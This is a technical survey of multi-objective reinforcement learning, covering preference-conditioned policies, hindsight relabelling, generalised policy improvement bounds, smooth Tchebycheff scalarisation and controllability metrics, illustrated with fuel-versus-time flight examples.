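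An ordinary memory discards its oldest episodes, so after a long spell of saving fuel it may hold no fast flights for the network to learn from. Abels and colleagues therefore added a second memory of whole episodes, chosen so that their returns covered a wide range of trade-offs. This helped a lot when the weights changed abruptly but made little difference when they changed gradually, because the ordinary memory was then already varied enough.

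### Sharing discoveries between weightings

A network can also find a good behaviour for one weighting while following another. Suppose that early in training it flies A when told to save fuel and C when told to save time. With λ = 20, the weighted total of fuel and time is 4,200 kg for A and only 3,600 kg for C. The ordinary update for the fuel-saving command uses only what the network would do under that command, so the network has to discover C again.

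Envelope Q-learning lets the fuel-saving command borrow C directly. Yang, Sun and Narasimhan (2019), in *A Generalized Algorithm for Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Policy Adaptation*, changed the maximum in the update. The ordinary version looks for the next action a′ that maximises w·Q(s′,a′,w). Theirs searches over other weightings w′ as well:

max over a′ and w′ of w·Q(s′, a′, w′)

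The update scores behaviours with the operator's weighting w and uses w′ to find alternative behaviours to score. In the example, the search finds that behaviour C, stored under the time-saving command, scores higher than A under the fuel-saving weighting, so the update uses C's value. Yang and colleagues proved that repeating the exact update leads to the best weighted return for every weighting. In practice, the network only approximates this, and each update searches a small random sample of weightings.

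They compared the envelope update with the ordinary one in four simulated tasks. In one, the learner moves down a branching tree to one of 64 fruits with different amounts of six nutrients. For random weightings, its choice fell short of the best one by an average of 0.6% with the envelope update and 1.6% without it. In a Super Mario game with five objectives, the average weighted score was 321 with the envelope update and 163 without it, though scores varied widely between runs. In a simpler treasure-hunting task, both versions were close to perfect.

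These tests could not reveal the problem with flight B, because Yang and colleagues made sure that the front in the treasure hunt was convex and that every fruit was the best choice for some weighting. Their method aims to recover only the convex coverage set, which is the set of outcomes that are optimal for at least one linear weighting. In the three-flight example, that set contains A and C but not B.

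### Mismatched scales and sudden jumps

*PD-MORL* (Basaklar, Gumussoy and Ogras, 2022) addresses the problem of objectives with different scales. In its example, the first objective ranges from 0 to 1 and the second from 1 to 10, with weights of 0.9 and 0.1. An action that scores (0.9, 1) has a weighted sum of 0.91, while one that scores (0.1, 10) has a weighted sum of 1.09. The second action ranks higher even though it scores only 0.1 on the objective to which the operator gave 90% of the weight.

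PD-MORL's update multiplies the weighted sum by the cosine of the angle between the weighting and the predicted returns, which is close to 1 when the two point in nearly the same direction. The cosines are about 0.75 and 0.12, so the products are 0.68 and 0.13, and the first action now has the higher score. Because the best returns don't always line up with the weights, PD-MORL also fits a function that converts each weighting into the direction of the solution it should produce. During training, it divides the range of weightings among parallel workers so that every part gets enough data.

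On simulated walking and swimming robots, Basaklar and colleagues report fronts up to 25% larger than earlier methods found, measured by hypervolume (the amount of outcome space a front dominates), with about a tenth of the trainable parameters. But the cosine correction changes what the command means. An operator who thinks "fuel matters much more than time" probably wants the correction. An airline that has calculated that a minute is worth 45 kg of fuel wants the plain weighted sum, and the correction could select the wrong flight for it.

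Lu and colleagues proposed an algorithm, CAPQL, that deals with jumps like the one at λ = 50. The outcomes between A and C are attainable on average, but they are optimal only at λ = 50, where every mixture is equally good, so training could settle on any of them. CAPQL adds a bonus to the reward that grows as the policy spreads its probability more evenly across actions. It adds the same bonus to every objective so that changing the weights doesn't change the bonus's size.

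To see the effect, leave out B and suppose the policy makes a single choice between A and C. If the bonus is 200 kg times the entropy of the choice (a standard measure of randomness), the best probability of flying A is

1 / (1 + exp[(1,000 − 20λ) / 200])

The chance of flying A is 12% at λ = 30, 38% at 45, 50% at 50, 62% at 55 and 88% at 70. The average flight now changes smoothly with the command, although each individual flight is still either A or C. At λ = 30, C's weighted total is 400 kg lower than A's, so flying A 12% of the time wastes an average of 48 kg. Lu and colleagues report leading results on several simulated robots and much less variation between training runs than with other methods based on linear weights.

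All of these algorithms need a formula for each objective, which is easy to write for fuel but hard for passenger comfort. In *Preference-based Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, Mu, Luan and Jia (2025) instead show a teacher two short stretches of behaviour and a weighting, ask which stretch is better under that weighting, and fit a vector reward to the answers. They then train the policy on this reward with Envelope Q-learning. They report that this did better than training on the true reward in simulated motorway driving and energy management.

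### Fuel against time in a simple vehicle

Friedman and Fontaine (2018), in *Generalizing Across Multi-Objective Reward Functions in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained a single policy on the trade-off between fuel and travel time. Their vehicle was a double integrator, a point that moves along a line and starts 90 units from its destination. The policy sets its acceleration u, which can be anything from −1 to 1. Each step uses |u| units of fuel and, until the vehicle arrives, adds 1 unit of time.

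The best solution is known, which makes this a good test. If only time matters, the vehicle should accelerate as hard as possible for half the distance and then brake as hard as possible. If fuel matters too, it should accelerate hard, coast, and brake hard. Suppose it accelerates for a time τ, brakes for the same time and stops at the destination. The trip then takes τ + 90/τ and burns 2τ of fuel. Minimising the weighted cost gives

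τ² = 90 w_time / (w_time + 2 w_fuel)

With equal weights, τ is about 5.5, and the trip takes 21.9 units of time and uses 11.0 units of fuel. The fastest possible trip takes 19.0 units of time and uses 19.0 units of fuel, so taking about 15% longer saves 42% of the fuel.

Friedman and Fontaine drew the weights at random and stored several extra copies of every step, each with a different random weighting and the reward recalculated to match. As the weight on time increased, the trained policy reached the destination sooner and burned more fuel. But it saved fuel mainly by accelerating more gently, whereas the best method is to coast. A vehicle that used only gentle acceleration and braking would need about 16.4 units of fuel for a 21.9-unit trip, about 50% more than one that coasts. The trained policy can't have been that wasteful throughout, since Friedman and Fontaine describe its results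 as close to the optimum. Even so, a policy can respond in the right direction to every change in the weights while using an inferior technique.

The policy failed at one end of the range, where time had no weight. Arriving was worth nothing there, so the best action was to stay still, but the policy kept accelerating slightly and burned fuel without ever arriving. In a two-dimensional version with separate fuel and time weights for each axis, the policy again followed the weights and neglected any axis that had none, so an operator who sets a weight to zero should expect the policy to ignore that objective.

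Two extra copies of each step gave the lowest average cost in the one-dimensional task. With too few copies, the training data had too little variety, and with too many, most of it came from weightings the policy hadn't been following. The task involved a frictionless point and no wind, so the results are better evidence about the training method than about aircraft.

### Relabelling a weighting

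The extra copies are a form of relabelling and are valid for much the same reason as relabelled targets. The fuel and time used in a step don't depend on the weighting, so the step's reward is easy to recalculate for any other weighting. As with relabelled targets, the learning algorithm has to be off-policy.

It is less obvious what the new weighting should be. A flight that turned 22° is a successful 22° turn, but a flight that took 70 minutes and burned 2.7 tonnes of fuel hasn't achieved a weighting in the same sense. In the three-flight example, it isn't the best flight under any linear weighting. Friedman and Fontaine avoided this question by drawing the new weightings at random.

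Shianifar, Schukat and Mason (2025), in *Hindsight Preference Replay Improves Preference-Conditioned Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, added two other kinds of copy to CAPQL. During the episode, their method stores each step again with a few weightings close to the one in use. At the end, it stores the whole episode again with a weighting meant to match the trade-off achieved. To compute this weighting, it passes each entry of the return through ln(1 + eˣ), which makes every entry positive, and scales the results to sum to one. The method can also reject a copy whose weighting fits the episode's return poorly.

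Over 300,000 steps on six simulated robots, this raised the average weighted return on four and the hypervolume on five. The biggest gain was on a humanoid, where the average weighted return rose from 323 to 1,613. On halfcheetah, a running robot, the weighted return hardly changed and the hypervolume fell by about 30%. Each result is an average of only five runs. Since the method adds both kinds of copy, the results don't show which kind caused the gains.

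The formula for the achieved weighting is questionable when objectives are costs. Flight A, the fastest, burns 3.0 tonnes of fuel and takes 60 minutes, so its return is (−3.0, −60). The formula turns −3.0 into about 0.05 and −60 into almost zero, so after scaling, nearly all the weight is on fuel. It would label flight A, which burns the most fuel, as an example of saving fuel, purely because of the units.

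### When relabelling narrows the trained range

Bonin, Strickland and Durand (2026), in *On Preference Coverage Collapse from Hindsight Relabeling in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, tested whether relabelling with the achieved trade-off helps. They used four algorithms: CAPQL, GPI-PD (which chooses the best action suggested by any of a stored set of weightings), and two hybrids of them. They ran each algorithm on nine simulated tasks, for a total of 36 settings, usually with 16 training runs per setting.

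Bonin and colleagues first had to repair the relabelling rule. The standard version sets negative returns to zero before scaling, so an objective whose returns are always negative can never receive any weight of its own. On the four tasks with an energy penalty, between 86% and 100% of the new weightings were useless because they put all the weight on one objective or split it equally. Bonin and colleagues instead scaled each objective between its lowest and highest values. On one of the tasks, which used a four-legged robot, this entirely removed the harm from relabelling.

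Even with the repaired rule, relabelling worsened performance in 19 of the 36 settings, improved it in one and had no clear effect in the other 16. The largest drop was 4.0 standard deviations of the final score.

The relabelled copies have correct rewards, but the weightings they contain cause harm. Suppose a half-trained hopping robot lurches forward and falls over, whatever weighting it receives. Relabelling stores each of these episodes under the same narrow trade-off, so the critic gets little training on any other. Where relabelling did harm, the policy scored less than 90% of the unrelabelled baseline on an average of 69% of all possible weightings. Bonin and colleagues call this loss of trained range preference coverage collapse. It occurs even though the program still draws commands from the whole range at the start of each episode.

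Several other explanations failed. Noise in the achieved trade-off explained little of the loss, since a less noisy estimate recovered only 7% of it. The critic's errors were smaller on relabelled steps than on the originals in 34 of the 36 settings, so it was learning the narrow range well. Falling over early made the damage much worse for the hopper, but two robots that never fall were among the worst affected. Bonin and colleagues found no significant effect on the two tasks where they tried random weightings in place of achieved ones, so the result doesn't count against Friedman and Fontaine's method.

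With CAPQL on the two-objective hopper, relabelling half of the steps did no harm, relabelling 75% lowered the score by 0.5 standard deviations, and relabelling all of them lowered it by 3.5. Keeping the original weightings on a minority of steps seems to be enough to preserve the range.

The proposed remedy is to blend the two weightings:

w_used = 0.75 × w_requested + 0.25 × w_achieved

If the operator asked for 0.7 on fuel and 0.3 on time, and the episode achieved 0.1 and 0.9, the stored copy uses 0.55 and 0.45, which is three quarters of the requested weighting plus one quarter of the achieved one. With this mix used for every task, 16 of the 19 settings that relabelling had harmed recovered, and the share of weightings with a serious loss fell from 69% to 6%. The one setting that had benefited from relabelling improved further, but another that relabelling had not harmed got worse by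 0.7 standard deviations.

These findings are hard to reconcile with the gains from hindsight preference replay, because both papers tested CAPQL on the same six robots:

| Robot | Shianifar and colleagues: average weighted return without and with relabelling | Bonin and colleagues: effect of relabelling, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 2,371 → 2,943 | −3.48 |
| Walker | 1,056 → 1,321 | −2.16 |
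| Halfcheetah | 1,617 → 1,603 | −0.63 |
| Humanoid | 323 → 1,613 | +0.12 |
| Ant | 1,823 → 2,061 | +0.04 |
| Swimmer | 22.2 → 22.1 | −0.48 |

The most likely explanation is the mix of training data. Shianifar and colleagues kept the original weightings, added others close to them, and aimed for relabelled copies to make up 30% to 70% of each training batch, which is mostly below the level at which Bonin and colleagues saw damage. They also trained for twice as many steps. This explanation is tentative because Bonin and colleagues say in one place that they stored relabelled copies alongside the originals, which is hard to reconcile with damage that appears only when nearly all the originals are gone. Neither paper tested the other's exact method. Until someone does, an engineer training a fuel-and-time policy has good reason to keep plenty of the requested weightings in the data and to be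 wary of replacing them with achieved ones.

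## What can be proved about commands that were never trained?

Training covers a finite number of commands, but an operator can enter any value in between. Several theorems bound how much return a controller can lose on a command it never trained on. Most of them concern weightings, and they apply only to particular ways of choosing actions, usually from a library of stored policies. They don't cover the single conditioned networks described so far, whose response to a new weighting depends on how the network interpolates.

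### Reusing stored policies under a new weighting

Barreto, Dabney and colleagues (2016), in *Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning*, start with a few policies, each trained for a different weighting. For each policy they learn its successor features. These are the discounted totals of the reward's components (the features φ) that will follow if the aircraft takes action a now and then follows that policy:

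ψ(s,a) = E[ φ₀ + γφ₁ + γ²φ₂ + … ]

If the features are minus the fuel and minus the time used in each step, ψ is the same as a critic that predicts each objective separately. *Optimistic Linear Support and Successor Features* (Alegre, Bazzan and da Silva, 2022) sets out this equivalence. The value of a stored policy under a new weighting w is w·ψ, so evaluating it requires no new flights.

Generalised policy improvement (GPI) evaluates every action under every stored policy and takes the action with the highest value. Suppose the stored policies are a fast one and an economical one, and the aircraft can either hold the throttle steady or reduce it. The fuel and time columns show ψ on a common scale.

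| Action now | Policy afterwards | Fuel | Time | Value with 0.6 on fuel, 0.4 on time | Value with 0.4 on fuel, 0.6 on time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hold | Fast | −0.80 | −0.35 | −0.62 | −0.53 |
| Hold | Economical | −0.50 | −0.75 | −0.60 | −0.65 |
| Ease | Fast | −0.70 | −0.45 | −0.60 | −0.55 |
| Ease | Economical | −0.40 | −0.80 | −0.56 | −0.64 |

The controller eases the throttle when fuel has more weight, because that action then has the best value (−0.56), and holds it when time has more weight, where holding is best (−0.53). It repeats this comparison at every step, so it can use the fast policy at one step and the economical one at the next. The resulting behaviour can be better than every stored policy, and Barreto and colleagues proved that, if the stored values are exact, it is at least as good as the best of them from every state.

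### How loose is the bound?

A second theorem compares GPI with the best possible policy for the new weighting. If each stored policy is optimal for its own weighting, then

loss ≤ 2/(1 − γ) × (φ_max × d + ε)

Here d is the distance from the new weighting to the nearest trained one, φ_max is the maximum length of the feature vector in one step, and ε is the largest error in any stored value.

With γ = 0.99, φ_max = 1, exact values and a distance of 0.1 (about the distance between weights of 0.70 and 0.30 and weights of 0.63 and 0.37), the loss is at most 2 × 100 × 0.1 = 20. Returns on this scale cannot exceed 100, so the controller could lose a fifth of that limit after a small change in the weights without violating the theorem. Raising γ to 0.999 raises the bound to 200 and the limit to 1,000, so the proportion stays the same. For a task that gives a single reward of 1 on arrival, the bound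 of 20 is uninformative because the return cannot exceed 1.

Barreto and colleagues point out that a large enough library of policies can cover the whole range of weightings. Guaranteeing a loss of at most 1 in the example requires a trained weighting within 0.005 of every possible weighting. This takes about 142 policies with two objectives and at least 11,000 with three.

In practice GPI can do far better than the bound. Barreto and colleagues trained a simulated two-joint arm to reach four targets and tested it on eight others. The features were the negative distances to all 12 targets, and each command put a weight of 1 on one target and 0 on the rest. Any two such commands are 1.41 apart, so the bound is 2.8 times the largest possible loss and guarantees nothing. Performance on the eight untrained targets still improved as the arm practised on the other four. However, the learner was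 predicting its distance to all 12 targets during training, so the test commands were new weightings of features it had learned to predict.

### Convexity and the choice of what to train next

A much tighter guarantee comes from how the best attainable value changes with the weights. *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* (2014) explains that the weighted value of any one policy is a straight-line function of the weights. The best value at each weighting is the highest of these lines, so it forms a convex curve, which never rises above a straight line drawn between two of its points. If engineers know the best value at two weightings, the line between them is therefore a ceiling on the best value at every weighting in between. The best stored policy provides a floor, and the loss from using it can't exceed the gap between the floor and the ceiling.

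Suppose returns are scaled to run from 0 to 1. The best policy for time alone scores 0.2 on fuel and 1.0 on time, and the best policy for fuel alone scores 1.0 on fuel and 0.2 on time. With equal weights, both policies have a value of 0.6. The best possible value is 1 when all the weight is on one objective, so it is at most 1 with equal weights, and either policy could fall short of the best by as much as 0.4.

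If we train a third policy for equal weights, and the best one scores 0.7 on both objectives, the largest remaining gap between the ceiling and the stored policies is at a fuel weight of 0.375 (and, by symmetry, 0.625). The ceiling there is 0.775 and the stored policies reach 0.7, so no weighting can lose more than 0.075. The distance-based bound allows a loss of at least 0.36 at the same point.

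The largest possible loss always occurs at a corner weight, where the best stored policy changes from one to another (or at an end of the range). Optimistic linear support uses this fact to decide what to train:

1. Train a policy for each extreme, with all the weight on one objective.
2. Find the corner weights of the stored policies.
3. At each corner, calculate the ceiling and subtract the best stored value.
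4. Train a policy for the corner with the largest gap, add it to the library, and return to step 2.

The process stops when no corner can be improved, or earlier if the engineer accepts a small remaining gap. It has to start at the extremes because convexity puts an upper limit on the best achievable value only between solved weightings. If training covered only fuel weights from 0.3 to 0.7, the solved values would not limit what a better policy might achieve at 0.1. *Multi-Objective Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2016) used this procedure with deep Q-networks (neural networks that estimate Q) to solve each chosen weighting.

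Alegre and colleagues combined optimistic linear support with successor features in an algorithm called SFOLS. They proved that once the policy library contains an optimal policy for every weighting, generalized policy improvement (GPI) is optimal for every weighting. If the library is incomplete, the loss is at most the smaller of the distance-based bound and the largest loss from using the best stored policy.

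The combination can need fewer policies than the theory requires. In a small treasure-hunting grid, GPI over three stored policies reproduced the outcome of every policy in the complete set. In a version of the arm task with four targets and successor features stored in neural networks, SFOLS solved the problem after training five policies. Training on randomly chosen weightings, or on the weighting where the library did worst, still fell short after three times as many. (The second method stops improving once it has solved the weighting with the lowest attainable value, even if others remain unsolved.)

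An optimistic ceiling may send the learner to a corner where there is little to gain. In *Sample-Efficient Multi-Objective Learning via Generalized Policy Improvement Prioritization*, Alegre, Bazzan and colleagues (2023) instead set each corner's priority to the improvement that GPI is certain to deliver over the stored policies. Suppose GPI over the first two policies in the example already achieves 0.65 with equal weights. The optimistic rule gives that corner a priority of 0.4, the most that training could add, while the newer rule gives it 0.05. Alegre and colleagues proved that their algorithm finds a complete library in a finite number of steps if each training run finds an optimal policy, and a nearly complete one if the runs come close. They also proved that the library never gets worse during training, so engineers can stop early.

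Both algorithms depend on how close each training run gets to the optimum. If the run with equal weights had stopped at 0.65 and the engineers mistook that for the optimum, they would calculate a ceiling of about 0.74 at a fuel weight of 0.375, although the true best value might be 0.775. A learning algorithm doesn't usually show how far its result is from the optimum, so the calculated gap can be too small.

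### Can the outcome change smoothly with the weighting?

Behaviour can change a lot even when the loss is small. With linear weights, the best value changes smoothly, but the flight that achieves it can jump, as it does between flights A (60 minutes, 3.0 tonnes) and C (80 minutes, 2.0 tonnes) in the earlier example. *A Single Deep Preference-Conditioned Policy for Learning Pareto Coverage Sets* (Kubo, Nakanishi and Ishii, 2026) proved that a different formula removes the jumps in the average outcome.

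The formula is smooth Tchebycheff scalarisation (Tchebycheff is another spelling of Chebyshev). It replaces the largest weighted shortfall from an ideal outcome with

τ log Σ exp( wᵢ × shortfallᵢ / τ )

where the sum runs over the objectives and τ sets the amount of smoothing. As τ approaches zero, the expression approaches the ordinary maximum.

The proof covers the same setting as the convexity result of Lu and colleagues, with finitely many states and actions (a tabular problem) and policies that may choose actions at random. With linear weights, all outcomes on a flat side of the convex set can score equally well, which allows the jump. The exponentials make the scoring function strictly curved, so exactly one attainable average outcome has the best score. Every outcome on the Pareto front is also the best for some weighting.

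Kubo and colleagues then proved that the best outcome is Lipschitz-continuous in the weights, which means that it moves by no more than a fixed multiple L of the change in the weights. This holds as long as every weight stays above some minimum δ. Suppose the policy can choose only between A and C, with τ = 0.1 and an ideal outcome 10% of the range better than the best attainable value on each objective. If w is the weight on fuel, the best share of A flights is

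1.1 − 1.2w + 0.1 × ln[(1 − w)/w]

or the nearer of 0 and 1 if the result falls outside that range. The table compares this with linear weights on the same scales.

| Weight on fuel | Linear weights: average time | Smooth Tchebycheff: share of A | Smooth Tchebycheff: average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 60 min | 82% | 63.5 min |
| 0.49 | 60 min | 52% | 69.7 min |
| 0.50 | Anything from 60 to 80 min | 50% | 70.0 min |
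| 0.51 | 80 min | 48% | 70.3 min |
| 0.70 | 80 min | 18% | 76.5 min |

Going from 0.49 to 0.51 adds 20 minutes with linear weights and about 40 seconds with the smooth formula.

The theorem guarantees that L is finite, but not that it is small. In this example, the outcome never moves by more than about 1.8 times the change in the weights, but the proof's formula for L gives about 6.5 million with δ = 0.1. Even with τ = 1, it gives about 625, which would allow a 0.002 change in the weights to move the outcome across its whole range. L also grows as the minimum weight approaches zero, so the guarantee is weakest for an operator who cares almost entirely about one objective.

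The smooth formula also changes what the command means. Its weights apply to shortfalls from an ideal outcome and don't set a fixed rate for trading one objective against another. Like PD-MORL's cosine correction, it therefore doesn't suit an airline that has already worked out what a minute is worth.

Continuity of the outcome is weaker than continuity of the controls, because two quite different policies can have the same average fuel and time. The theorem doesn't determine which one training will find. Kubo and colleagues proved that their exact algorithm gives policies that vary continuously with the weighting after any finite number of updates, but they left open whether this also holds in the limit.

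They provide no such proof for neural networks, but they tested a network version against five other methods on eight simulated tasks with discrete actions. It had the best average rank on hypervolume (1.75, compared with 4.25 for linear weights). Its lead on expected utility was within the margin of error (3.12, compared with 3.38 for the next-best method). These measures show how good the set of outcomes is overall, but not whether behaviour jumps between neighbouring weightings.

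### Using the policy for a nearby target

A target that isn't in the training set may be close to one that is. If the controller simply substitutes the trained target, a lemma that Barreto and colleagues use on the way to their main bound limits the damage:

loss ≤ 2δ/(1 − γ)

In this formula, δ is the largest difference between the two targets' rewards over all states and actions. The dynamics are the same for both targets, so if their rewards are close everywhere, a policy that does well under one must do nearly as well under the other.

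Suppose the small drone has a policy for 22 metres per second and receives a command of 21. The reward is the negative of the speed error divided by 10. Changing the target by 1 metre per second changes the reward by at most 0.1, so at γ = 0.99 the loss is at most 20. A drone that starts at 21 and settles at 22 loses 0.1 on nearly every step, or about 10 in all, so the bound is only about twice the actual loss.

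The lemma limits how much return the operator loses, but it doesn't guarantee that the drone will meet the new command, and in this example the drone is still flying at the wrong speed. The lemma measures the loss against the best attainable return, so it also applies to impossible commands. For example, no policy can hold level flight at 10 metres per second, which is below the drone's stall speed, but the lemma can still certify a policy as close to the best possible for that command.

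The argument fails if the reward is binary. Suppose the reward is 1 within 0.5 metres per second of the target and 0 otherwise, and the target changes from 22.0 to 21.9. A drone flying at 22.45 succeeds under the old command and fails under the new one, so δ is 1 and the bound is 200, twice the largest possible return. A policy that holds 22.0 would satisfy both commands, while one that settles at 22.45 would satisfy only the old one, but the lemma gives the same bound for both policies.

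*Model-based Reinforcement Learning and the Eluder Dimension* (2014) notes that discontinuous rewards usually lead to discontinuous values, although random disturbances help to smooth the values. If random gusts change the drone's speed with a standard deviation of 0.5 metres per second before each reward, moving the target by 0.1 changes the chance of success by at most about 0.07. The bound therefore drops from 200 to about 14.

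The discount factor also matters. *Certifiable Reachability Learning Using a New Lipschitz Continuous Value Function* (2024) studied tasks where a vehicle must reach a target region while avoiding obstacles. A large discount factor could make the value function discontinuous and destabilise learning, while a small one made the method too conservative about which starting states it certified for success. In drone racing and motorway driving, a value of 0.95 kept the function continuous without making the method too conservative.

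General conditions for smooth values are hard to satisfy. One result, which *Leveraging Prior Knowledge in Reinforcement Learning via Double-Sided Bounds* (2023) takes from earlier work by Rachelson and Lagoudakis, requires smooth rewards and

γ L_p (1 + L_π) < 1

L_p measures how strongly differences in state and action carry over to the next state, and L_π measures how strongly the policy's action responds to a difference in state. The condition can be applied to targets by treating the target as part of the state. The target stays fixed during the flight, so a difference between two targets never shrinks and L_p is at least 1. At γ = 0.99, L_π then has to be below about 0.01, which means that, on the scales used in the condition, the policy's action may change by only about 1% of any change in the target. A policy that meets this requirement has smooth values because it almost ignores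 its command. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so a responsive policy may still have smooth values, but this theorem can't be used to prove it.

Some training methods assume smoothness without proving it. *Exploration via Hindsight Goal Generation* (2019), whose method picks intermediate targets for practice, assumes that a policy's value is similar for nearby targets. The paper acknowledges that this may not hold everywhere and relies on it only in a limited region.

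### From the proofs to a real controller

Value errors are the most serious practical problem for GPI. The bound contains the term 2ε/(1 − γ), so at γ = 0.99 an error of 0.1 in the stored values adds 20 to the permitted loss, as much as the distance of 0.1 did. If returns run up to 100, keeping the error to 0.1 means an accuracy of one part in a thousand for every state and action. Engineers can measure a network's errors on test flights, but the largest error may be in a state the aircraft didn't visit.

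GPI is also sensitive to overestimates because it always takes the highest value. In the throttle example with more weight on fuel, overestimating "hold, then economical" by 0.05 raises it from −0.60 to −0.55, enough to make the controller hold the throttle when it should ease it. Each policy added to the library increases the chance of such an error. Barreto and colleagues reduced the problem by continuing to update whichever stored values were determining the action. This can be done during training, but not after the network is frozen before flight.

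A single conditioned network can also use GPI. The controller evaluates its critic at several trained weightings, scores the resulting values with the operator's weighting, and takes the action with the highest score. The theorems are then relevant, but their guarantee weakens as the critic's worst error grows. They provide no guarantee if the controller uses the actor's output directly.

The proofs also assume that the dynamics don't change after training. Successor features record what followed each action in training, so in a strong headwind the stored times are too short, even if the weighting is familiar. A new weighting can't correct this, because it changes only how the controller adds up the predictions. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026) warns that even linear scalarisation can become very complicated when the transition probabilities are uncertain and differ between models.

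A new command may also involve something the features leave out, such as noise over a town. *Transfer in Deep Reinforcement Learning Using Successor Features and Generalised Policy Improvement* (2018) shows that some guarantee is still possible when no weighting of the features reproduces the new reward. For example, if the reward for flying quietly differs by at most 0.05 per step from one the features can express, the lemma for nearby rewards limits the extra loss to 10 at γ = 0.99.

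All of these theorems concern expected returns. In a simulator without randomness, a policy that always picks the same action in the same state gets exactly its expected return, so the guarantee applies to every flight. If there are gusts or the policy chooses at random, a single flight's return can differ from the expected return. The smooth Tchebycheff policy in the table flies either A or C each time, so its smoothness doesn't apply to single flights.

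## Does behaviour follow the command within the trained range?

The theorems about stored policies don't cover a single network that takes the command as an input and outputs an action, so engineers have to run such a network under many commands and measure what it does. The results are easy to misread, even when every command lies well inside the trained range. A policy can get a high score on the usual metrics for weightings even if its behaviour doesn't depend on the weighting it is given. It can also have a good average over targets while missing some of them every time.

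### Four scores for a set of outcomes

Researchers usually test a preference-conditioned policy under many weightings and score the resulting set of returns. De las Heras Molins and colleagues describe the weaknesses of the four most common scores.

- Hypervolume is the amount of outcome space that the outcomes dominate, measured from a poor reference point. With two objectives, each outcome and the reference point are opposite corners of a rectangle, and the hypervolume is the area of all the rectangles together, counting overlaps once.
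- Sparsity measures the gaps between neighbouring outcomes. It adds up the squared gaps on every objective and divides by the number of outcomes minus one. A low value counts as good because closely spaced outcomes give the operator a finer choice.
- Expected utility takes, for each weighting, the best weighted return anywhere in the collection, and averages these over the weightings.
- Cosine similarity is the cosine of the angle between a weighting and the return it produced, again averaged. It is 1 when the two point in the same direction.

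Suppose each of three policies flies with fuel weights of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8. Fuel and time scores run from 0 (worst) to 1 (best), and the reference point is zero on both.

| Policy | (Fuel, time) scores at the three weights | Hypervolume | Sparsity | Expected utility | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follows the weighting | (0.2, 0.9), (0.6, 0.6), (0.9, 0.2) | 0.48 | 0.25 | 0.71 | 1.00 |
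| Does the reverse | (0.9, 0.2), (0.6, 0.6), (0.2, 0.9) | 0.48 | 0.25 | 0.71 | 0.63 |
| Ignores the weighting | (0.7, 0.7) every time | 0.49 | 0 | 0.70 | 0.90 |

The first two policies have the same hypervolume, sparsity and expected utility, although the second is reversed and saves fuel only when the operator asks for speed. The scores match because they depend on which outcomes occurred, not on which weighting produced them. Expected utility is calculated as if the operator will get the best flight in the collection, so the reversed policy scores 0.71 even though it delivers an average weighted return of 0.43.

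The policy that ignores its weighting has the best hypervolume and the best sparsity. Hypervolume is higher for outcomes in the middle of the range. For example, (0.7, 0.7) alone covers an area of 0.49, while (0.9, 0.2) covers only 0.18. Its sparsity is zero because its three flights are identical, with no gaps between them.

Cosine similarity does compare each weighting with its own result, but a balanced result is never at a very wide angle to any weighting. A policy that always scores equally on every objective has an average cosine similarity, over all possible weightings, of about 0.88 with two objectives and 0.84 with three. The measure also doesn't show which objective the policy favoured too much. With equal weights, results of (0.9, 0.2) and (0.2, 0.9) get the same value.

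### Controllability as a rank correlation

To fill this gap, de las Heras Molins and colleagues measure controllability, the degree to which a change in the command produces the intended change in behaviour. For each objective, they rank the weightings by the weight on that objective, rank them again by the return on it, and compare the two rankings with Spearman's correlation. If there are no ties, this is

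ρ = 1 − 6 Σd² / [n(n² − 1)]

where n is the number of weightings and d is the difference between a weighting's two ranks. The value is 1 if the return always rises with the weight, −1 if it always falls, and near 0 if the two are unrelated.

Suppose an aircraft burns 3.0, 2.8, 2.4, 2.5 and 2.1 tonnes of fuel when the weight on the fuel objective is 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9. The return is minus the fuel burned, so the returns rank 1, 2, 4, 3 and 5. Two flights are each one rank away from the order of their weights, which gives ρ = 1 − 12/120 = 0.9. In the table above, the policy that follows its weighting gets 1 on both objectives, and the policy that reverses it gets −1. The correlation is undefined for the policy that ignores its weighting, because its returns don't vary.

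Kendall's correlation is an alternative based on how many pairs of flights are in the right order. Here nine of the ten pairs are, which gives a value of 0.8. The researchers recommend it if the only assumption is that returns rise with weights. They prefer Spearman's correlation if returns should also rise roughly in proportion to the weights, because it accounts for the size of the rank differences.

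### Three games and thirty weightings

The researchers compared three agents in each of three games. The first was the conditioned version of PPO, which took the weighting as an input. The second trained under the same varied weightings but never received them, and the third was ordinary PPO with a fixed reward. Only the first can respond to a weighting, so a useful score should at least distinguish it from the other two.

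In the Tetris variant, the agent earns rewards for clearing several lines at once, dropping pieces fast and rotating them. In Snake, many snakes share a grid, eat food or the remains of other snakes, and lose reward for collisions. The third game is a battle between two teams of five, with rewards for experience points and destroyed towers and a penalty for dying. The researchers trained 30 agents of each type per game. They chose the best runs by game performance and by return under equal weights, then tested them on 30 evenly spaced weightings.

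Hypervolume singled out the conditioned agent only in Tetris:

| Game | Fixed reward | Varied weightings, not given as input | Conditioned on the weighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battle game | 1.33 | 0.34 | 0.37 |
| Snake | 1.17 | 0.31 | 1.02 |
| Tetris | 0.13 | 0.12 | 0.43 |

The researchers scaled every return to between 0 and 1 and placed the reference point 0.1 beyond the worst values, so the largest possible hypervolume with three objectives is 1.1³ = 1.331. The fixed-reward agent in the battle game came within 0.001 of that maximum, so it must have come close to the best recorded return on all three objectives at once. It played very well, but an operator could not steer it.

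The other scores were little better at separating the conditioned agent from the others. Removing the weighting input lowered expected utility by only 2% to 11%, much less than the spread between weightings. Cosine similarity was slightly higher for the conditioned agent in two games (0.85 against 0.79 for the fixed-reward agent in the battle game, and 0.72 against 0.65 in Tetris) and tied in Snake at 0.78. Sparsity did differ in every game, but the conditioned agent scored worse because its outcomes were more spread out.

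The rank correlations are far more informative. All of them are statistically significant (p < 0.001) except those for towers and food.

| Game | Objective | Reward | Correlation between weight and return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tetris | Clearing several lines | Up to 1 | 0.87 |
| Tetris | Fast drops | 0.02 | 0.73 |
| Tetris | Rotation | 0.01 | 0.70 |
| Battle game | Experience points | 0.0017 | 0.74 |
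| Battle game | Avoiding death | −1 per death | 0.52 |
| Battle game | Destroying towers | 4.53 | 0.06 |
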